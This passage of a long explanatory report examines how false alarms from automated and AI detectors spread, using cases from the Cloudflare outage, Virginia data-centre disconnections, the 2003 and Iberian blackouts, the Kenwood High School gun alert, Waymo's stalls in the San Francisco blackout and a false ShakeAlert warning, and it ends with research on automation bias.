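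Leaving the unverified alarms out of the training data causes a different problem, because the only confirmed failures left are the early ones and those the model missed. In one of the disk collections, 19% of the failures remained usable. By the last period, models trained this way caught 44% of failures, compared with 71% for models trained on the true outcomes. Li and colleagues got better results by counting each unverified alarm partly as a failure and partly as a normal case. If 80% of alarms proved true in earlier tests, the weights are 80% and 20%. On Azure, this gave an average F1 of 69%, compared with 62% for leaving the alarms out and 73% for using the true outcomes.

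Engineers might also record an alarm as false because no failure followed, when the response may have prevented the failure. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give an example of this in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, where a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a mistake. A model retrained on such cases might stop warning about patients who need help.

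In their other example, the prediction brings about the outcome. A hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a stem-cell transplant patient's chance at 9%, so the patient doesn't get the treatment and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model puts the chance for these patients at 0%. If the first estimate was too low, the new data will seem to confirm it.

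There is little evidence for this slower loop. Balcarcel and colleagues use hypothetical patients, and the Azure study measured accuracy, not outages. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a response hides what would have happened without it. For example, if a security system isolates a server before any damage occurs, its operators may never find out whether the files were about to be encrypted.

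Operators can find out how often the alarms are right by withholding the automatic response from a random selection of them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest a similar test for hospitals, in which some units use the model and others don't. The drawback is that some of the alarms that get no automatic response will be true.

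## How one error sets off many systems

Most of the loops described so far ran inside a single company, but a false alarm can also do damage across many organisations in two ways. One is a shared trigger, where a single threshold, file, model or event makes many systems respond at the same moment. The other is successive trips, where one system's response changes conditions for its neighbours and sets off their detectors.

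A shared trigger can set off systems that have no connection to each other. A thousand computers that load the same faulty file will fail together even if they never exchange a message. When one system's trip causes the next, the systems must be connected, for example by a power line, but their detectors can come from different makers and have different settings. Some events combine both patterns.

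### Why shared errors are worse than separate ones

Suppose 100 companies each run an automated responder that wrongly takes something offline on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, there is an average of one false response a day, and a day with ten or more comes about once in 36,000 years. Now suppose all 100 responders load the same data file, which is bad on 1% of days, and go wrong only on those days. The average is still one false response a day, but all 100 responders now go wrong together about once every 100 days.

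No company can tell from its own records whether its errors are independent or shared with other companies, because it has one mistake every 100 days either way. The difference matters to anyone who depends on several of these companies. A backup with a second company protects a customer well against independent errors, but not at all against a bad file that both companies use.

Even if only a tenth of each company's false responses come from the common file, all 100 companies go down together on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

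### A bad file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for a very large number of sites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. Its Bot Management product uses a trained model to score every request, and a low score means the request probably came from a bot. Customers can write rules that block low-scoring requests.

The model relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits it considers in each request. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because attackers change their methods quickly. On 18 November 2025 a bad version of the file caused what Cloudflare (2025) calls its worst outage since 2019.

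At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database that supplies the file. The query that builds the list asked for the columns of a certain table, but it didn't specify which database the table was in. Until then it could see only one. After the change it could also see the underlying tables in a second database, so it returned a large number of duplicate rows. The proxy, the software that handles each web request, reserved memory for at most 200 features and was using about 60. The new file went over the limit. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, since twice 60 is only 120.)

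Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently:

- The new proxy had no code to handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors got an error page.
- The old proxy kept running but couldn't calculate scores properly, and gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked low scores then turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Customers without such rules noticed nothing.

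The old proxy's failure counts as a mass false alarm from an AI detector because a product built on a trained model flagged everyone as a bot and automatic rules acted on it. The error came from a broken input file rather than from the model itself. When the score was missing, the software reported the worst possible one. A fixed formula that depended on the same file could have failed in the same way.

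The new permissions reached the database gradually, a normally sensible precaution that made this fault harder to recognise. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. Traffic recovered and failed again until the whole database had the change and every file was bad. Internal errors rarely behave like that, so staff suspected a large attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page.

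The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Until 13:05, engineers worked mainly on Workers KV, a storage service that was returning errors because the proxy in front of it was failing. They then switched that service and Cloudflare's login product back to an older proxy, which reduced the damage. They stopped distributing new feature files at 14:24, and by 14:30 a correct file had reached the whole network. The last services recovered at 17:06. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, agrees with the company's account of the crash.

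Systems meant to help caused some of the other damage. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that was down. Customers whose rules were blocking real visitors may therefore have had no easy way to switch the rules off. Debugging software added information to every error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processor time to slow the traffic that still got through.

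Cloudflare released the database change in stages, but the file that depended on it spread across its whole network within minutes. The company later redesigned how it distributes that file.

### Three dips in a minute

Fixed thresholds can also act as a shared trigger, even if each owner has set up its own equipment. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts (MW) disconnected from the power grid at almost the same time. The *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains why.

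A lightning arrestor, a device that protects a power line from surges, failed and short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second. They then reconnected it in case the fault had cleared, as faults caused by lightning usually do. But this fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal each time.

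| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Data centres have batteries or flywheels that carry the computers through such short dips, and many return to grid power as soon as the voltage is normal. But some also count the dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, the data centre moves to its backup supply and stays there until somebody switches it back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and didn't return for hours.

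The sudden loss of demand left power stations producing more than customers were using. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above its nominal value. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that raise it.

NERC does not give the number of data centres. *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, a Data Center Dynamics article that credits Reuters, puts it at 60, while *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) says about 70. The accounts differ more on the danger. Data Center Dynamics writes of "drastic action to avoid widespread blackouts", but NERC says that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened reliability. NERC's account of that evening is probably more accurate. NERC is concerned that the same behaviour will be harder to manage as data centres grow.

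The dips were real, so the counters worked correctly, but the rule wrongly classed the grid as having become too unreliable to use. One line had failed, and the voltage at the data centres returned to normal within 66 milliseconds each time.

For a single data centre, the rule makes sense. In the action threshold, c is the cost of some fuel and the time of whoever switches the supply back, while b may be the loss of every computer in the building, so even weak evidence that the grid is unreliable justifies disconnecting from it. But c is small only because it excludes the effect on the grid. That effect is negligible when one data centre disconnects, but when 60 do so in the same second, the grid operator has a large imbalance to correct. No single data centre has much reason to include that imbalance in its calculation.

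NERC attributes most of the lost load to the counting rule combined with the line's repeated reconnection. It asks grid companies to consider such loads when they choose how often a line should try to reconnect. A longer pause between attempts might have kept the count below three.

The same thing has happened at least twice since. On 17 February 2025, another line fault led to the loss of about 1,500 MW. Blunt and Hiller reported that this came from roughly 40 data centres. On 22 July 2026, the loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest ever for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. McLaughlin of Reuters reported that the disturbance could be felt as far away as Chicago.

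The 2026 event combined both routes. A mechanical failure took a line out of service, and this shared trigger led data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. Their departure raised the voltage, which led data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect too. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, slightly more than the net fall of 3,779 MW in PJM's total load.

PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Wind and solar plants used to cause a similar problem, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. No binding rule yet requires data centres to stay connected through a routine fault. PJM expects NERC to include one in its standards in 2027.

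A telephone network can fail in much the same way. At 4:05 am on 8 November 2023, the Australian company Optus lost its internet, mobile and fixed-line services nationwide (Parliament of Australia, *The Optus network outage*). About 90 of its routers had received more routing information than their safety limits allowed, and each disconnected itself for protection. Optus told the Senate in a submission that the limits were the manufacturer's default settings (quoted in iTnews, *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*). It also told the inquiry that its team had not known about this fail-safe and that none of its reviews had identified the risk (Parliament of Australia, *Risk and resiliency*). The outage affected about 10 million customers, some for as long as 12 hours, and around 2,700 emergency calls failed to get through (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends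 greater accountability*). The routers were responding to a real excess of routing information, but a limit meant to protect each one did little good when it disconnected all 90 together.

### How relays spread the 2003 blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 in North America is the standard example of successive trips. It depended on distance relays, detectors that protect power lines from short circuits. A distance relay divides the voltage on its line by the current to get the apparent impedance. In a short circuit, the current is very high and the voltage very low, so the apparent impedance is small. The relay disconnects the line if the impedance falls below a set value.

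Heavy load has a similar effect, only weaker. The current rises because the line is carrying more power, and the voltage sags because the surrounding grid is under strain. Here are some illustrative numbers for a relay that trips below 60 ohms:

| Condition of the line | Voltage (kilovolts) | Current (kiloamperes) | Apparent impedance | Relay's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200 | 1 | 200 ohms | None |
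| Short circuit | 60 | 10 | 6 ohms | Correct trip |
| Heavy load, sagging voltage | 170 | 3 | 57 ohms | False trip |

Choosing the setting involves the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. A lower setting would avoid the false trip, but the relay could then miss distant short circuits, which look less extreme. The relays had to detect these because they also served as a backup in case the equipment on the next line failed to clear a fault.

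That afternoon, three major lines in Ohio sagged into trees and short-circuited. Relays correctly disconnected them, and their load moved to other lines. The local control room's alarm software had stopped working, so its operators got no alarms for these real faults. At 4:05 pm, a relay disconnected the overloaded line between the Sammis and Star substations, although that line had no short circuit. Its load moved to lines further away and overloaded them too. By 4:13 pm, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power.

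The joint US–Canadian investigation treated the loss of the Sammis–Star line as the moment when a local problem became an uncontrollable cascade. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may touch a tree, so operators would have had to act soon. But they usually have minutes to reduce demand during an overload, whereas a relay that wrongly registers the overload as a short circuit disconnects the line within seconds.

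### The Iberian blackout

The trips in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through high voltage instead of heavy load. The blackout was the first of this type in Europe and the continent's most severe in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on an investigation by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, finds no single cause.

Reactive power, measured in MVAr, flows back and forth between equipment and an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Voltage rises where the grid has too much reactive power and falls when something absorbs it. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day. When a relay disconnected one of them because the voltage was too high, that generator stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage at other generators rose further.

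| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |

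Voltages had already been rising. The grid had begun to oscillate half an hour earlier, and operators reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm it. This worked but pushed voltages up, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Many wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that the 500 MW reduction would have removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The plants lost at Granada had been absorbing another 165 MVAr.

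The panel found that several generators disconnected too early. Some had relays set to trip at voltages the rules required the generators to withstand, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. At least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

Another problem was where the relays measured voltage. The rules generally refer to the voltage at the point where a plant joins the grid, but a relay may be on the plant's side of a transformer, where the voltage can be quite different. Just before the first trip, the main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, about 4.5% above its nominal 400 and still within the normal European limit of 420. If a transformer's setting adds 5%, the relay behind it measures almost 10% above nominal. Some transformers can adjust their settings automatically, but according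 to Albustami and Taha, they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. Synchronism was lost 22 seconds after the Granada trip, which is shorter than that wait.

Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports the panel's view that such settings can disconnect generators unnecessarily. Whether these trips are false alarms depends on which hazard is being considered. The voltage inside the plant may have been too high for its equipment, even though the plant was supposed to tolerate the voltage on the grid.

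Nobody knows how many of the early trips were premature. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the panel couldn't establish the cause of most of them because the owners said they had no fault recordings. Correct settings might not have prevented the blackout either. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that level, which left little or no margin. Voltages did go above 435 kilovolts, pv magazine reports, so many relays were probably right to trip by then.

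Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short, worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It reacts to low frequency, but the grid's main problem was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to raise further. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Albustami and Taha give a condition for one trip to cause the next. In simplified form, with the transformer left out, a relay trips if

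S × Q ≥ h

Q is the absorption lost in the previous trip, S is how much each lost MVAr raises the voltage at this relay, and h is the margin left before the relay's limit. If S is 0.01 kilovolts per MVAr, the loss of 165 MVAr at Granada raises the voltage by 1.65 kilovolts, which trips a relay with a margin of 1 kilovolt. A relay with a margin of 2 kilovolts doesn't trip, but it has only 0.35 kilovolts left, so the loss of another 35 MVAr nearby will trip it too.

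### The branching ratio

A simple model describes how far successive trips are likely to go. The branching ratio, r, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One initial failure causes r others on average, those cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

| Branching ratio (r) | Expected total failures from one initial failure |
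|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total rises steeply as r approaches 1. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 has little effect, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade that keeps going stops only when there are no more systems left to disrupt.

Cascades vary widely in size. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for random counts. With r = 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the initial failure, yet the standard deviation of the total number of failures is 30, three times the average. Most cascades are small, and a few very large ones account for much of the damage. Even with r = 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out early.

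The model combines the two routes. If a shared trigger causes m initial failures, the expected total is m/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the expected total is two for one initial failure and 120 for 60 simultaneous failures. In the Virginia event of July 2026, the second wave was 37% of the size of the first. There was no third wave, but if each later wave had been 37% of the size of the one before, the total would have been about 4,700 MW. In Spain, the three main losses were 355, 727 and 928 MW, a pattern consistent with r above 1. But a single event provides too little data to estimate r.

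The best estimates come from records of power line failures. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (2018) describes 10,942 automatic line outages at one North American utility over 14 years. The records show when each line failed but not why, so researchers group the outages by time. If more than an hour passes without an outage, the next one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, outages less than a minute apart belong to the same "generation", and each generation counts as the parent of the next. This method gives 6,687 cascades, most of which have only one generation.

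*Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) divides the number of "child" outages by the number of "parent" outages to get r = 0.28. About 26% of the cascades had more than one outage, 2.7% had more than five, and 0.7% had ten or more. Spreading roughly doubled the chance of more than one outage but raised the chance of more than five about tenfold.

Some of the 0.28 may be coincidence, because unrelated outages sometimes happen within the same hour. To check, *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) gave the outages random times and repeated the calculation. The ratio fell to 0.08, so chance doesn't explain most of the measured spread. But this doesn't prove that one outage caused the next. If a storm brings down six lines in half an hour, the outages look like a cascade in these data, even though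 the storm caused all six.

A long-run average can also hide dangerous days. If r were 0.25 on 97 days out of 100 and 1.25 on the other three, with equal numbers of outages each day, the average would still be 0.28. Blackouts like the one in 2003 happen on days like those three, when lines are already overloaded or out of service. An operator who looked only at the average would expect each initial failure to cause about 0.4 more, and would probably not worry.

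The model also doesn't directly represent the physics of how failures spread, which *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) presents as a tradeoff for needing much less data. It treats each failure's effects as independent of the others. But in the Iberian example, the relay with 0.35 kilovolts left had survived one trip and was far more likely to fail at the next, so r rises as the cascade goes on. It can also fall if the failures isolate the damaged area from the rest of the grid.

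These estimates apply to power lines. The ratio may be very different for chains of cloud services or AI agents, and it could change whenever someone adds a connection.

### Relying on the same few AI models

Many organisations now use language models from the same few companies to read their alarms. If the models make the same mistake everywhere at once, they will be a shared trigger, as Cloudflare's feature file was. None of the outages in this section involved a language model, and there is little evidence yet on how often this would happen.

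In the disk-fault experiment by Clark and colleagues, two agents with different designs made the same wrong diagnosis every time. The model may be the reason, since both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study's main comparison. But the logs may also have been so misleading that any model would have made the same mistake, and one fault is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

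Organisations that use the same model can still fail at different times, because each one gives it different data. A model that misreads file migrations will raise a false alarm at one bank that moves its files in March and at another that moves them in June. The mistakes coincide only if something else affects many organisations at once. An update to a widely used program might make thousands of computers behave in the same unfamiliar way on the same evening. The model's supplier might also release a new version, which would give every customer the same new weaknesses at about the same time. The faulty updates to Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike's software spread in this way.

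A supplier can correct a mistake for all its customers as quickly as the mistake spread. Once Cloudflare's engineers had identified the bad file, they needed only minutes to send a good one to the whole network. If the same fault had been in 100 separate products, 100 teams would each have had to find it.

Spreading organisations over several models makes shared failures smaller but more frequent. In the earlier example, the responders at 100 companies go wrong together on one day in 100. If those companies are divided equally among five models with independent errors, each model still fails on one day in 100, so some group of 20 companies goes down about every 20 days. The average number of false responses stays the same. Whether this is better depends on how much load the remaining companies can absorb. If the companies share a load that uses 70% of their total capacity, the other 80 can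 take over when 20 fail, but no company is left to take over when all 100 fail.

This benefit disappears if the five models make the same mistakes, which may happen if they were trained on similar data. Operators can test for this by running two models on the same set of old alarms with known outcomes. If each model is wrong on 5% of them and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.25%. If both are wrong on the same 4%, the second model adds very little protection.

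## What human reviewers can and cannot stop

Many organisations put a person between the alarm and the action, partly because a person may notice a mistake that every copy of a model makes. This reviewer needs four things to stop a false alarm:

- Time. The review has to finish before the action does its harm.
- Independent evidence. The reviewer needs something besides the detector's verdict, such as the camera picture or the migration ticket.
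- Authority. The reviewer must be able to cancel the action, and everyone else must know whose decision counts.
- A channel for the cancellation. It has to reach everyone who received the alarm, including people who heard about it second-hand.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers had enough time and evidence to cancel a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway.

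### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating crisps and waiting for a ride home after football practice. The county's schools connect their security cameras to Omnilert's Gun Detect, AI software that looks for objects resembling firearms, and it flagged Allen.

An alert is supposed to pass several people before police respond. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's own staff check alerts above a set threshold and forward some of them to the school system. The school system's safety staff then validate or cancel each one, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and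 Community Update* (2025), which gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a safe schools facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

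Allen said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

An investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the crisp bag, according to The Banner. It found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that bias played a part and questions whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white.

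On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. Their complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four, that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that Omnilert's staff missed the error when they reviewed the alert. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review.

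According to the complaint, which cites the Inspector General, over 99% of the county's alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the Inspector General's figures were more specific. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. If those rates apply to the same alerts, 1,000 flags lead to 40 forwarded alerts and fewer than 0.4 police calls. Some of the alerts that didn't require a call involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't all mistakes.

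### Where the cancellation got lost

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The Inspector General found that someone viewing an alert this way on a phone can overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

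At 7:17 pm the alarm left Omnilert's system when the principal told the resource officer, who then told the precinct. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* summarises the complaint as saying that the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and the officer forwarded it. A phone call or a screenshot doesn't update when somebody cancels the original alert, so the precinct received what looked like a new report of an armed person, although someone from its own department had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes earlier. WMAR reports that the Inspector General found, more generally, that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

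The first officer arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, which left plenty of time to correct the mistake. A call to any of the three reviewers would have been enough. But people at the school may not have been sure whose decision counted. The Banner reports that the school system's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then issued a clarification. The school system now says administrators should take any concerns directly to its senior safety officials.

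Calling the police was reasonable for somebody who didn't know about the cancellation. A real gun at a school can kill people, so even a small chance of one justifies some response. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gun.

Sending alerts to more people also raises the chance that someone will overlook a cancellation and call the police. Suppose each recipient does this once in 10,000 cancelled alerts. Over 1,000 cancelled alerts, the chance of at least one needless police response is 78% with 15 recipients and 39% with five. The Inspector General recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, train staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

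The Lawyers' Committee, which represents the students, wants police dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it would work however the alert reached the precinct. But it requires the caller to say that the report came from an AI alert, which the group also wants responding officers to know.

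### How a review queue grows

The Kenwood reviewers had one alert to handle. When many alerts arrive together, reviewers may run out of time even if each case is easy.

Suppose five reviewers each need two minutes per case, so together they can handle 150 cases an hour. If 600 cases arrive per hour, 100 come in during the first ten minutes and the reviewers finish 25. That leaves 75 waiting, so a new case waits half an hour for review.

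Let λ be the number of cases arriving per hour and μ the number the reviewers can handle. If λ is greater than μ, a case that arrives after the surge has lasted for a time t has to wait

(λ/μ − 1) × t

Here λ/μ is 4, so every extra minute of surge adds three minutes to the wait.

| Reviewers | Cases handled per hour | Cases waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 75 | 30 minutes |
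| 10 | 300 | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 450 | 25 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | 600 | 0 | no growing backlog |

The delay also continues after the surge ends. If arrivals fall back to 100 an hour after ten minutes, the five reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 50 cases an hour, so they need another 90 minutes to clear the 75 cases.

Five reviewers could keep up with 600 cases an hour by spending 30 seconds on each, but that may only be enough time to read the alert and agree with it. If they take longer, cases will queue, and the designers have to choose what the system does in the meantime. Review stops very little during a surge if the system acts whenever nobody answers in time, but making it wait for an answer can also do harm through the delay.

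### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion.

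The signals really were dark, so these requests weren't strictly false alarms. Many of the checks were probably unnecessary, though, because the cars already had a workable rule for such junctions. The power cut made many cars ask for help during the same few hours. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo director told city supervisors that the cars had coped fairly well early on, but that requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening.

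KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the same hearing, on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of operators to vehicles. If all 70 were on duty, each would have about 43 vehicles. At one minute per check, an operator could answer each vehicle about once every 43 minutes, while a car driving through a blacked-out district may reach a dark signal every few minutes. Only part of the fleet was in San Francisco, so the actual ratio that evening was probably better.

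City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA and KQED both report more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, but one car can stop several times, so the number of separate cars may have been lower.

Cars often sat in a traffic lane while they waited for an answer. According to SFCTA, at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator in January of "a small number of instances" of obstruction. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

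Emergency workers who wanted a car moved then had to wait in a second queue. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds.

Answering requests in the order they arrive may not be the fastest way to clear the streets. In a comment on the blackout, Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first.

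Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked during smaller outages. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told supervisors that it had improved staffing and begun to prioritise problems by urgency. The formula for the wait depends only on λ/μ, so halving the number of requests shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff.

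Waiting for remote staff would have been much safer in the Cruise collision, but in the blackout, waiting caused the damage. A system that stops until a person answers is safe only if it can stop somewhere harmless, which is why Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

### An earthquake warning with no time for review

Some hazards move too fast for human review, even when the reviewer has no backlog. ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), detects the first waves of an earthquake and warns people before the stronger shaking reaches them. The damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they cover 100 kilometres in about half a minute. If someone spent two minutes reviewing each warning, the damaging waves would reach everyone within 400 kilometres before the warning went out.

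On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a warning for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) says phones received it through the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and their own operating systems. Some of those phones were in the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles away. The system's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that ShakeAlert had sent alerts to too many people before, but never a completely false one.

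The system had false readings from five seismometers, but these amounted to about three independent errors. Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres caused three of the readings, a faulty seismometer caused the fourth, and local noise in a built-up area caused the fifth. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient, and the USGS is changing how it recognises false triggers.

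Accounts differ on when the USGS withdrew the alerts. They went out at 8:06 am, according to a USGS post reproduced by 2 News Nevada (2025). The agency cancelled them "several minutes later" according to Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, but about an hour later according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, writes that the earthquake disappeared from the USGS website moments after the alert. These reports may describe different steps, such as deleting the web entry and announcing the cancellation. The USGS's own account does not include a cancellation time.

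ShakeAlert can also trigger automatic actions, such as slowing trains. The USGS describes only warnings to people, so it's unclear whether this alert triggered any of those actions.

Sending such warnings without review is still sensible. The alert told people to drop and hold on to something sturdy, which is only a minor inconvenience for most of them if there is no earthquake. A cancellation can't prevent that, but it can stop them from evacuating a building or calling the emergency services afterwards.

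### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a false alarm because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the available evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to monitor. Some of the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

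Experts also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
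|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists had the image in front of them, so access to the original evidence wasn't enough to prevent errors. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got over half of the cases wrong when the advice was wrong.

Training people about AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them got sound advice throughout and scored 85% on average. The other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and averaged 73%. The loss is smaller than in the mammogram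 experiment, and the doctors with bad advice must have rejected much of it. But the trial was small and used written cases, so the figures may not carry over to a hospital or a security centre.

### Alarm fatigue

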